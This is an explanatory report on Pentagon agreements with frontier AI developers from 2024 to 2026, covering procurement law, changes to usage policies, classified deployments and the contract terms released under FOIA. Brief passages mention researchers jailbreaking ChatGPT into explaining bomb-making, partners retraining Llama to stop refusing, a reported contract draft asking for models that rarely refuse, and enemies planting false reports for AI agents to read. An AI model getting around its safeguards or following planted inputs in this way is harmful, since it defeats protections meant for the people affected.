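# US Defense Department contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in 2024 and 2025

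## How the Pentagon buys AI from commercial developers

In June and July 2025 the US Defense Department signed agreements, each worth up to $200 million, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to try their artificial intelligence on military work. These four American companies are frontier AI developers, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which most people know as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The Pentagon was buying access to existing commercial software, with usage rules that the developers had written mostly for businesses and the public. By September 2026 its relationship with Anthropic had broken down so badly that officials expected to move all classified AI work off the company's models within weeks, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Much of what happened in between depended on what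 kind of agreement the parties had signed, who held it, and whose computers ran the model.

### From studying generative AI to buying it

The buyer in 2025 was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central office for data and AI. It drafts strategy and policy, builds shared digital infrastructure, and spreads tools that have worked in one part of the department to the rest. Its main predecessor was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the department founded in 2018. In December 2021, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered a successor that would report directly to her, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

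ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in August 2023 Hicks set up Task Force Lima inside CDAO to work out what the military should do with generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. In CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), the task force found uses for the technology across the department but also listed its faults, including invented answers, security holes, reasoning that nobody could inspect and weak testing methods. It urged leaders to deploy the tools only where they suited the job. Pilot projects were already running short of computing power. Because staff might paste sensitive material into public chatbots, the task force wanted the department to expand its own experimental chatbots quickly as an alternative.

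It advised the department to use commercial models and talent, and to spend its own research money only where commercial products fell short of military needs. It also advised the department to make sure it could license frontier models and to write an acquisition strategy for them, because purchasing rules designed around hardware were causing delays.

In December 2024 the department closed the task force and opened an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which CDAO ran with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley. AFCEA, a military communications association, reported a starting budget of $100 million. In Federal News Network's *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell*, Radha Plumb, then head of CDAO, described the change as a move to "actual execution." CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* lists priority uses that include human resources, legal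 analysis, operational planning, weapons development, autonomous systems and cyber operations, so any developer who dealt with CDAO after that point had public notice of these intended uses. The four frontier agreements followed about half a year later, and CDAO (2025) announced that it had used its own purchasing authority to make them.

A month after the last of those awards, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved CDAO down a level, under the department's research and engineering chief. The Congressional Research Service called this an effective demotion, and Jack Shanahan, the first director of the 2018 centre, took it as a signal to the force that AI was no longer a priority. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, disagreed, arguing in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the office could now move faster. CDAO's work since then, especially a chatbot portal for the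 whole department, fits Mapes's account better, although the portal's popularity is weak evidence of the office's standing within the Pentagon.

### An other transaction agreement, step by step

CDAO used an other transaction agreement, a legal form so named because it is not a standard procurement contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement. NASA pioneered these agreements after 1958, and Congress later let the Pentagon use them, first for research and then for prototypes. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reports that the Pentagon committed more than $18 billion under them in fiscal year 2024, about ten times the $1.8 billion of eight years earlier. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made them the default for programmes on the department's software acquisition track.

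The process starts with a need that qualifies as a prototype project. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* defines the term loosely enough to include a "pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can therefore be a prototype if the military is trying it on something new. The project must also meet one of four conditions, usually that a "nontraditional" defense contractor participates significantly. That label is broad enough to include Microsoft, which GAO's table of the largest recipients lists as nontraditional.

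The solicitation comes next and has no set form. The Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023) advises buyers to describe a problem and let companies propose the solution. It allows short white papers, live demonstrations, hackathons or oral pitches instead of a long written bid. The law requires competition only "to the maximum extent practicable".

The two sides then negotiate, starting from what GAO calls a blank sheet of paper. An agreements officer, who has the power to bind the government, settles the price, payment milestones, intellectual property terms, grounds for termination and how to handle disputes. Larger deals need higher-level approval. If the department expects a prototype to cost between $100 million and $500 million, counting every option, the head of the contracting office must make a written finding. Above $500 million, the department must also notify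 Congress 30 days in advance. An agreement with a $200 million ceiling falls in the lower range, so this law does not require advance notice to Congress.

The company collects payment as it reaches milestones. The decision on whether the prototype succeeded has large consequences, but the criteria are flexible. An official must find in writing that the project met its key technical goals, satisfied the measures in the agreement, or produced an unexpectedly good result that justifies going further. According to the *Contracting Cone*, a Defense Acquisition University reference for the department's buyers, officials can declare one part of a project successful while other parts are still under way.

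A successful prototype can lead to follow-on production, a further award to put the prototype into wide use. If the original selection was competitive, the department may give this award to the same company without a new competition. Other Pentagon organisations may make their own follow-on awards based on the same prototype, and the prototype's ceiling does not cap them. These potential awards make a small first agreement commercially attractive. How often prototypes lead to follow-on awards is hard to establish because, GAO found, the department could not reliably trace which ones had led to production contracts. Of 18 weapon programmes that GAO examined, only two planned to use the no-competition route and ten planned to move to standard contracts, partly because officials wanted a better view of costs. One of the two was a software project, and its officials thought the route suited software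 better than hardware.

### How this differs from a standard contract

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook that supplies default terms for nearly everything. Most of those defaults don't apply to an other transaction agreement, so terms the parties don't negotiate may be missing from it.

A company that loses a standard contract can protest to GAO or to the US Court of Federal Claims. Solosky and McCarty, two procurement lawyers, explain in *Seeking Connection (to a Procurement or Proposed Procurement)* (2025) why this seldom works for other transaction agreements. GAO will consider whether an agency should have used this type of agreement, but it will not review the choice of winner. The court has issued conflicting rulings. In one 2025 case, *Raytheon*, the judge took a fairly broad view of the court's power to hear such protests. In another, *Telesto*,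 the court held that a company could challenge the initial choice of an other transaction, but this left companies effectively unable to protest again until the agency decided to make a follow-on award. A rival AI developer that thought CDAO had chosen unfairly in 2025 would therefore have had few ways to challenge the decision.

Data rights are also negotiable. Standard contracts sort the government's rights in technical data and software into fixed categories. According to training slides from the Public Contracting Institute, those categories do not apply to other transactions, although agencies often borrow from them in negotiations. For an AI model, the negotiated terms can determine whether the developer may train on what military users type, or who keeps a customised version when the agreement ends.

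Standard contracts and other transactions differ most in how they handle disputes. Under a standard contract, the Contract Disputes Act sets the procedure. The contractor normally keeps working while it pursues a claim, and the usual remedy is money. The Act does not cover other transactions, so Tillipman (2026) notes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that an AI company working under one has dispute procedures, remedies and rights to walk away only if the agreement includes them. Neither arrangement gives much protection to a company whose main worry is how its product will be used, because the standard procedure resolves a claim long after the event and an other transaction may not include a procedure at all.

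A standard purchase usually begins with a notice on a public government website. Agreements called "other transactions" don't have to, and the Pentagon's guide warns that such notices tend to reach only companies already used to government work. Officials must still report each agreement to the public federal procurement database, which shows the vendor and the amounts but not the terms. The proposals and business plans that companies submit are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act for five years.

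### Reading a "$200 million contract"

The figure in a headline is nearly always the ceiling, the most the government may pay. The amount it has legally committed is called the obligation.

A hypothetical company, Halyard, signs a prototype agreement with a $100 million ceiling, made up of a first task worth $4 million and two options worth $16 million and $80 million. On signing day the government obligates $4 million, and Halyard announces a $100 million contract. A year later the government exercises the smaller option and funds it in full, bringing the obligation to $20 million. By then Halyard has finished milestones worth $9 million and has been paid that amount. If the government never exercises the $80 million option, it owes nothing for it. Under the Pentagon's guide, optional milestones become part of the agreement only when the government exercises and funds them.

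Real agreements can have a wider gap between ceiling and spending than Halyard's. The Army gave Microsoft an agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets, then shrank the programme after technical problems. By April 2025 it had obligated about $1.4 billion, roughly 6 percent of the original ceiling. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* likewise cautioned at the time that the Pentagon would spend the full $800 million on the frontier agreements only if CDAO exercised every option. A ceiling can also understate eventual spending, because it excludes any follow-on production.

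### How a model reaches military users

Once an agreement is signed, the model can reach users in three ways. The developer can supply it directly to the department under its own agreement, often with engineers to help. A cloud host such as Amazon or Microsoft can offer it alongside its own services in the separate data centres it operates for government customers. A third party can also build the model into a larger product. The most important such integrator here is Palantir, a data-analysis company whose Maven Smart System brings military data together for commanders and intelligence staff. Tillipman notes that Claude reached classified networks as part of Maven, separately from Anthropic's 2025 agreement with CDAO.

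The Pentagon's widest route to commercial AI is now GenAI.mil, a department-wide website with a choice of chatbots. It offered Google's Gemini before adding Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). About 3 million military and civilian workers have access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, 2026), and Graham reported in September that most of them were using it (*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026).

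However the Pentagon buys a model, the sensitivity of the data determines where the model may run. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by impact level. Level 2 is for public and other low-risk information. Levels 4 and 5 are for controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but still needs protection, such as personnel files or technical drawings. Level 5 is for the more sensitive information in this category. Level 6 covers data classified up to Secret, and top-secret systems are above that level. GenAI.mil is cleared to level 5, according to CDAO's *Organization*, so nobody may put classified material into it.

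Approval applies to a particular service on a particular system, so the same model can be available at level 5 through one host and barred from level 6 everywhere. Getting approval is slow. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT entered the portal only after months of security testing. By then, more than a year had passed since OpenAI signed with CDAO. Competitors therefore cannot quickly match a company whose model already runs on classified systems, and a customer that relies on that model cannot quickly replace it.

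### Where limits on use can sit

Written restrictions are one of two ways developers limit what customers do with their models. A developer's usage policy lists permitted and forbidden uses, and may forbid designing weapons or tracking individuals, for example. A government customer can negotiate exceptions, or the parties can put a restriction into the agreement itself. Written restrictions can specify purposes precisely, but enforcing them requires someone to notice a breach and have a remedy worth using.

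The other way to restrict use is technical. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, and they can add filters, which are separate programs that screen its inputs and outputs. These controls act at the moment of use without involving a lawyer, but they are crude. A model asked to summarise a batch of messages usually cannot determine whether the writers are foreign soldiers or American citizens, and the legality of the request may depend entirely on that. It may also refuse an analyst who has a good reason to summarise a captured bomb-making manual.

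How a model reaches military users affects both the developer's contract terms and its technical safeguards. When a model runs inside an integrator's platform, the developer's terms may bind the integrator while a different contract governs the military user. Filters work only as long as the developer can keep them running and see what they catch, which is hard on a classified network that somebody else operates. Contract terms and safeguards can also conflict. In January 2026, Hegseth directed that the department's AI contracts should permit any lawful use, but a model supplied under such a contract could still decline a lawful order. Tillipman asks whether the contract or the refusal would prevail and finds no settled answer. Hegseth also directed the department to use models free of usage-policy constraints that might limit lawful military work, which Tillipman reads as covering refusals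 as well as contract text.

The four developers' dealings with the Pentagon raise three questions. The first is what a company stood to gain from an agreement that guaranteed little money but might lead to production awards and a place on classified networks, and what it would give up to get that. The second is whether the work changed the developers' safety priorities, which should show in their usage policies, in what their models refuse and in how much testing they did before deployment. The third is how dependent each side might become on the other, since a developer can come to rely on the Pentagon's business, and the Pentagon on a model it cannot easily replace.

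## 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic open their models to military customers

At the start of 2024, OpenAI's published rules barred military use of its models. By December the company had agreed to train models for an arms maker's anti-drone systems, and American intelligence and defense agencies could use Anthropic's Claude on a system cleared for secret data. Both companies signed with CDAO the following summer.

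### OpenAI removes "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited any "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and named "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. That day OpenAI published a new policy without the words "military and warfare", as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported. The new text told customers not to "use our service to harm yourself or others" and gave developing or using weapons as an example. Read literally, the old policy banned all use by the armed forces, even for payroll. The new policy allowed uses like payroll but left room for interpretation about how closely other military uses could relate to weapons.

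OpenAI made the change without announcing it. When The Intercept asked about it, spokesperson Niko Felix first said the rewrite was meant to add clarity, because a principle such as not harming others is easy to grasp and applies in many settings. He would not say whether that principle ruled out all military use. He confirmed that no one, including the military, could use OpenAI's technology to develop or use weapons, injure people, destroy property or break into computer systems.

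In a later email Felix added that OpenAI wanted to take on some national security work and was already helping DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, develop tools for securing open-source software. According to a fuller version of the statement in Army Technology, OpenAI thought it unclear whether its old ban on "military" uses allowed such projects. Anna Makanju, its vice president of global affairs, gave the same account at Davos on 16 January. She told BNN Bloomberg (2024) that many people had read the "blanket prohibition on military" as excluding uses they considered desirable. Her examples, reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Ends Military Ban for Cybersecurity, Veteran Projects* (2024), were DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and early talks with the government about preventing veteran suicide.

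The DARPA work had started before the ban went, so the new wording at least partly caught up with what OpenAI was already doing.

Critics objected within days. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, told The Intercept that the new policy put legality ahead of safety, since much weapons work is lawful. She also expected that models would make military operations less precise and harm more civilians because they invent facts. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the new language vague and asked how OpenAI would enforce it. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, argued that a company could now supply the systems around a weapon, such as command and control, while claiming to have nothing to do with weapons. Khlaaf's point about legality is slightly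 overstated, because the surviving ban on weapons was much stricter than the law. Suchman's argument has held up better, since OpenAI partnered with Anduril later that year.

Pentagon officials had their own doubts about the technology. Hicks, the deputy secretary, had said in November 2023 that most available AI products were not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles. A month earlier, Alvaro Velasquez, a DARPA programme manager, told an industry symposium that researchers he funded had got ChatGPT to explain how to make a bomb. The Washington Times (2024) quoted him as saying that such models were "a lot easier to attack than they are to defend".

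### Sales through Microsoft

OpenAI's rules had never fully controlled who used its models, because Microsoft, its largest investor, also resold them. Microsoft began offering GPT-4 to defense customers in June 2023, while OpenAI's ban was still in effect. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models Despite Ban* described Pentagon experiments with Microsoft's version that year, citing a report in Wired. Microsoft confirmed only that the service became available to the government in 2023, under Microsoft's terms. Poulson's *'Your AI is Your Rifle'* described an October 2023 Microsoft presentation at Los Angeles Air Force Base that listed many defense uses for the service.

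Microsoft also suggested using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, in command-and-control software. When The Intercept (2024) reported this in April, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had taken no part in the pitch and had not sold any tools to the Defense Department.

On 30 September 2024, US Africa Command, which runs American military operations across most of the continent, justified buying cloud services from Microsoft without considering other suppliers. The justification document, which The Intercept obtained and reported on in *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* (2024), listed "OpenAI tools" among the features the command considered essential. The whole purchase came to less than $15 million, with no separate figure for OpenAI's software. OpenAI said it had no partnership with Africa Command and referred questions to Microsoft. Khlaaf,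 by then at AI Now, found it alarming that the command described the tools as accurate when they were known to make things up.

OpenAI's denial probably described its contracts accurately, but it did little to answer the worry about military use, since a soldier could use the same model through Microsoft's cloud without a contract with OpenAI. Lazzaro (2024) noted in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* that Microsoft and Palantir had also agreed in August 2024 to offer GPT-4 to defense and intelligence agencies in classified settings.

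By then OpenAI was preparing to sell directly. In June it appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board. It hired Katrina Mulligan, a former Pentagon official, to run national security partnerships, and in October it hired Palantir's head of information security. It also signed with Carahsoft, a reseller that handles government purchasing. Lazzaro cited a Fortune count of 83 active Pentagon contracts for generative AI, worth between $4 million and $60 million each, none of which named OpenAI as the contractor.

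In a memorandum on 24 October 2024, the White House directed the Pentagon to adopt AI faster but forbade uses out of line with democratic values. OpenAI (2024) published its own position the same day. It argued that democracies should lead in AI and that, with safeguards, the technology could help them protect people, deter adversaries and prevent wars. It gave mild examples of possible work, including logistics, translation and the study of civilian harm. Its product policy and national security teams would check each proposed use against the company's rules and values. OpenAI had therefore replaced a public ban with internal, case-by-case judgments.

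### Anthropic keeps its rules and writes exceptions

Anthropic instead kept its general restrictions and negotiated exceptions to them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from 6 June, forbade all customers from producing or designing weapons and from tracking a person's location or communications without consent. It listed "battlefield management applications" as an example of such tracking. An intelligence agency could hardly do its job under that rule, but the policy's introduction let Anthropic use contracts with certain governments to "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities" if Anthropic judged the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate.

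Anthropic's summary of the rewrite for users, *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy*, covered new disclosure duties and high-risk uses but left out the clause on governments. The company explained the exceptions publicly that June in *Expanding access to Claude for government*. The exceptions allowed carefully selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic gave three examples: fighting human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, designing or using weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations.

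Anthropic said it made the exceptions because its service agreements had to fit governments' unusual missions and legal powers. It limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a grade in its own scheme for matching safeguards to a model's dangerous abilities. A model at a higher level would need a new decision. This was the year's only rule change that tied military or intelligence access to how dangerous the model might be.

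OpenAI changed a single set of public rules for everybody, so outsiders could see what it had removed. Anthropic's clause allowed it to expand a particular agency's permissions without changing its public rules. Outsiders would learn of this only if Anthropic chose to tell them, as it did in some detail in June 2024.

Anthropic may also have begun working with intelligence agencies before it made its exceptions. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that Anthropic had collaborated with the CIA and Australia's Office of National Intelligence since at least late 2023. The article doesn't describe the work, so it is unclear whether it needed an exception.

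### Claude reaches secret-level systems

On 7 November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that US intelligence and defense agencies could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's AI platform. Palantir's environment, which ran on Amazon's cloud, was accredited for Secret data (Impact Level 6). Claude had become available there earlier that month. In the joint release, published by Business Wire as *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS*, Palantir described itself as the first industry partner to bring Claude into classified environments.

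The companies listed fairly ordinary office tasks: sorting large amounts of data, spotting patterns, and reviewing and drafting documents. They also promised to help officials make better-informed decisions in "time-sensitive situations while preserving their decision-making authorities". As evidence, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, cited an American insurer that had used 78 AI agents built on Palantir's platform and Claude to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. This is a seller's anecdote, and underwriting differs greatly from intelligence work, where the information may be incomplete or deliberately false.

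In June Anthropic had described an exception for analysing foreign intelligence, and in November it was selling to "intelligence and defense" customers through another company's product. The November announcement came with no new rule, and the release did not mention the June restrictions or explain how they would apply to Palantir's users. Selling through Palantir had a clear appeal for Anthropic because Palantir had both the accreditation and the customers. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) observed that companies already used to government contracting had a head start. By July 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude was part of workflows on classified networks, and that national security agencies were also using Claude Gov, a set of models built for them.

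Meta opened its Llama models to American defense users in the same month. It worked through 14 partners, including Lockheed Martin, Anduril, Palantir and Amazon, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*. Meta lets others download and modify Llama, so its partners could change the model itself, which Palantir could not do with Claude. Scale AI, a data company, trained a version called Defense Llama to help plan military operations and analyse an enemy's vulnerabilities. Meta had less control over what such a model would refuse, because a partner could retrain it to stop refusing.

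### OpenAI and Anduril

On 4 December 2024, OpenAI moved into air defense by announcing a partnership with Anduril, a start-up that makes drones, sensors and other military hardware, as well as the software that connects them, Lattice. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) called it OpenAI's most significant move into defense so far. The two companies would train OpenAI's models on Anduril's records of drone threats and operations to help Anduril's systems "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time", according to the release reprinted in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024).

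OpenAI did not change its written policy for the partnership. The policy still prohibited using its models to develop or use weapons or to destroy property, and an enemy drone is property. The companies assigned the models to combine urgent data, reduce the load on human operators and improve their understanding of the situation. That work is allowed if "using a weapon" means only firing it, but looks prohibited if the phrase also covers identifying targets. Suchman had pointed to this ambiguity in January.

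OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, justified the partnership as defensive, saying it would protect American military personnel and help national security officials use the technology responsibly. Shooting down an attacking drone is among the easiest military uses of AI to justify, since it saves lives and usually kills nobody. The work would focus on drones, but the release also described a threat from crewed aircraft, and a model that can sort aerial threats quickly would be useful against both.

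The companies also appealed to competition with China, arguing that if the United States fell behind in AI, adversaries without its commitment to freedom could use the technology against other countries. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) noted that this view of a global race was now common in Washington, while arguments about AI's reliability and long-term safety continued. The race is a reason for the American military to have good AI, but it could justify lifting almost any restriction, so it is a poor guide to which ones a developer should keep. OpenAI's October argument about democracies has the same problem unless the company's internal reviews sometimes reject a proposed use.

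The companies also offered human oversight as a reassurance. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) later argued that this reassurance may be weak, because officers who are supposed to check a machine's recommendations can become too willing to accept them. That risk is probably greatest with systems meant to save operators time, such as those used in drone defense.

### The Pentagon sets up its pilots

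The Pentagon's AI Rapid Capabilities Cell opened that same December. AFCEA reported that its starting budget was $100 million. CDAO assigned it 15 areas of use, drawn from Task Force Lima's findings. Clark reports in *DOD's Chief AI Officer Launches Rapid Capability Cell, Frontier AI Pilots* that the cell would begin with four "Frontier AI" pilots, two for warfighting and two for running the department.

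CDAO planned to run the pilots as small experiments with the military's combatant commands. The cell would also pay for "sandboxes", closed areas on government networks where staff could test models safely. Troops would try frontier models during CDAO's regular Global Information Dominance Experiments and report back to the developers. Plumb, CDAO's chief, announced another $40 million for small and nontraditional businesses working on generative AI. Much like Anduril, she argued that the US should move quickly because China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were adopting AI faster, and that America's advantage lay in its private companies.

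The official account named no model developers. The cell's entire starting budget was also half the ceiling that each of the four companies would get in 2025, so at the end of 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had little public evidence that CDAO would soon offer awards that large.

### Which came first, the rules or the money

Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract* called the June 2025 agreement the company's first formal Pentagon contract. That seems right if one leaves out collaborations and Microsoft's sales. Breaking Defense (2025) listed the Air Force Research Laboratory among OpenAI's existing government clients, along with NASA, the Treasury and Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory under the Energy Department.

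A contract with US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare headquarters, came after OpenAI's agreement with CDAO. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001* (2025) shows a one-year prototype agreement for "AI platform training" that began on 16 October 2025. It can be mistaken for an earlier deal because hardly anyone noticed it until Poulson reported it in spring 2026. The government obligated the full $3.5 million, about 75 percent more than the roughly $2 million it obligated when OpenAI signed with CDAO. Poulson points out that Nakasone used to lead Cyber Command, but presents no evidence that he influenced the award.

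| Date | Event | Distance from that developer's CDAO agreement |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Microsoft starts selling GPT-4 to defense customers | 24 months before |
| January 2024 | OpenAI drops its ban on "military and warfare" | 17 months before |
| June 2024 | Anthropic explains its exceptions for governments | 13 months before |
| September 2024 | Africa Command makes its case for buying OpenAI tools through Microsoft | 9 months before |
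| November 2024 | Claude becomes available on Palantir's secret-level system | 8 months before |
| December 2024 | OpenAI and Anduril announce their partnership | 6 months before |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's Cyber Command agreement begins | 4 months after |

These dates show that the developers did not rewrite their rules in response to a Pentagon offer of $200 million. When OpenAI dropped its ban, Task Force Lima was still studying the technology and the Rapid Capabilities Cell did not exist. Three months later, OpenAI still said it had sold nothing to the department.

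Money is harder to dismiss as a motive. Felix said in January 2024 that one aim of the rewrite was to be able to discuss national security projects, and the hires and the reseller agreement followed within the year. Anthropic said openly that it was adapting its contracts to suit government customers. But a company that wanted democracies to have the best AI would have done much the same at about the same time, so the timing isn't evidence for one motive over the other. The timing is also consistent with pressure from competitors, since Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all announced defense work within about five weeks. Google dropped its own pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025, five months before it signed with CDAO.

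## The four prototype agreements of 2025

CDAO signed nearly identical agreements with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Each had a ceiling of $200 million, but at signing the Pentagon committed only about $2 million to each company. Besides supplying software, the developers agreed to advise the department on its AI strategy, join its exercises and forecast the risks of their own upcoming models. Much of the detail became public only in September 2026, after The Intercept had sued for the contracts.

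### What the Pentagon announced

NBC News reported that planning for the agreements began under the Biden administration. The Department of Defense announced the first award, to OpenAI's government arm, OpenAI Public Sector, in its daily list of contracts on 16 June 2025. The company would build prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains" ("enterprise" means the department's own administration). The department described the agreement as "fixed amount", so the two sides had agreed on the payments in advance and the government would not reimburse costs.

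The next day, a CDAO official said in Breaking Defense's *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* that the work would go beyond the language models the department already had. It would "prototype agentic workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with limited supervision. The official also said that CDAO would announce deals with other frontier companies within weeks.

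OpenAI used the occasion to launch OpenAI for Government, an initiative that brought its existing public-sector work under one name. OpenAI (2025) said the initiative aimed to give public servants better tools and spare them paperwork. An OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that every use would have to follow the company's usage policies, which still prohibited developing or using weapons.

The other awards came on 14 July. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google Public Sector and AIQ Phase LLC. On the same day CDAO named its four partners as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so xAI must have signed through AIQ Phase. The three July notices differ only in the company's name, its address and the agreement number. They share a typing error, which suggests that officials reused one text.

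CDAO said that the department would gain experience with frontier models and that the developers would learn more about national security problems. Doug Matty, then head of the office, expected the tools to serve warfighting, intelligence and business systems. CDAO was already giving combatant commands and senior staffs access to general-purpose models through an Army service, and it had put models into Maven and into Advana, the department's main data-analysis platform. Staff who only wanted a chatbot therefore had other ways to get one, but the new agreements gave CDAO a direct relationship with the developers.

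The companies' announcements were upbeat. Anthropic described a two-year agreement that would draw on its technical expertise and its Claude Gov models. *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) presented Google's award as support for the department's use of AI and cloud computing. The Intercept later found the official announcements light on detail, and none of the Pentagon's four notices named a specific task that a company had to perform.

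### What the lawsuit brought out

The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the government produced more than 400 pages of the 2025 agreements and later amendments. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* quotes from them at some length, so readers can compare its interpretation with the wording. The Intercept discloses that it is also suing OpenAI over copyright.

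Many of the pages are heavily redacted. The Pentagon added items to its purchases as the work went on, and the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The pages therefore reveal more about what the companies promised in 2025 than about what they have done since. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026, which covers classified networks, has a section headed "System Oversight" with no readable text.

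The Intercept notes that none of the Google or xAI papers it received has an oversight section. However, the government had not yet released the other companies' equivalent classified-network documents, which are the most likely to contain one. The available papers therefore don't establish that OpenAI negotiated some form of oversight and its rivals did not.

It is also unclear whether every released page is final. The Intercept had asked only for signed contracts and told the Pentagon to leave out drafts, and no document in the set is marked as a draft. But when its reporters asked about wording on how rarely OpenAI's models should refuse requests, OpenAI said the text was a draft it had rejected. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and said days later that it was not final. According to The Intercept's *The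 Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), the lawyer promised the correct document but could not say when it would arrive.

If officials released one draft by mistake, they may have released others. The provisions that all four agreements share are more reliable, because an error in them would have to appear in all four companies' documents.

### What each side gives and receives

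The agreements call for the companies to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" anywhere in the armed forces. Because this purpose is so broad, much of the early work was finding out what the models would be good for.

The developers knew what their models could do and roughly what the next ones would add, while the department knew its own missions. Under an "information sharing" provision in all four agreements, the companies brief officials on their models' performance, case studies of current or likely uses, and where they expect the technology to go. In return, they may receive briefings on military operations and threats, the department's plans for adopting AI, and "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases".

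A benchmark dataset is a collection of test problems with a way of scoring the answers. If the military gave a developer 500 realistic supply problems, for example, the developer could see which ones its model got wrong and work on those. Companies without an agreement have few ways to get such material and would have to guess what military users need. Whether a developer may also train its models on the material depends on the data rights it negotiated, which The Intercept does not describe.

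All four companies also give feedback on the department's plans for adopting frontier AI, so that the technology can be "delivered and scaled to meet the warfighter's needs". Under its agreement, Google is to "inform DOD and CDAO strategy on frontier AI and AI". Google also briefs officials, in classified and unclassified settings, on how adversaries use AI.

This arrangement is a problem because a company that sells AI helps write the plan that will guide how much AI its customer buys, and may see that plan before competitors do. The department can reduce the problem by comparing what the four companies tell it, since each has a reason to point out weaknesses in the others' products. Comparing them won't help much in deciding whether the military needs so much frontier AI, because all four have an interest in saying it does.

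The agreements also provide for policy work. Engineers and policy experts from each company join Pentagon officials in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented situation and decide how they would respond. For example, they might discuss what a headquarters should do if an enemy planted false reports for an AI agent to read. Officials would learn how the models can fail, and developers would learn how commanders make decisions and which rules they must follow. The companies also give briefings and training, and Google was to lead several seminars on responsible use of AI.

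For hands-on prototyping, the shared text describes "iterative refinement of frontier AI models to address real-world challenges", with intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems as examples. In practice, military users try a model on a task and report what goes wrong, the developer adjusts the model or the software around it, and the users try again. The developer contributes its best models and its engineers' time in return for a fee and for feedback from users whose work it could not otherwise observe.

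Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge who studies AI in military conflict, told The Intercept that this appeared to be the first explicit account of how closely the developers and the Pentagon work together. She described engineers working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The quoted text that the agreements share names broader fields than these, but the redacted parts may well support her description.

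Goodfriend also pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were still claiming to have firm limits on autonomous weapons long after they had signed contracts to work on "autonomous systems". The two positions can be consistent, since the phrase covers uncrewed supply trucks and, arguably, software agents that patch computers. But it is broad enough to include weapons, and The Intercept quotes nothing from the 2025 text that rules them out.

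OpenAI's February 2026 amendment has the clearest language on placing engineers with military users. Under it, OpenAI embeds engineers to help government employees install and use its system, and these engineers can go to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands. The quoted parts of the 2025 agreements describe a looser arrangement, in which company staff take part in exercises, briefings and the refining of prototypes. They do not establish that all four companies agreed from the start to send people to operational headquarters.

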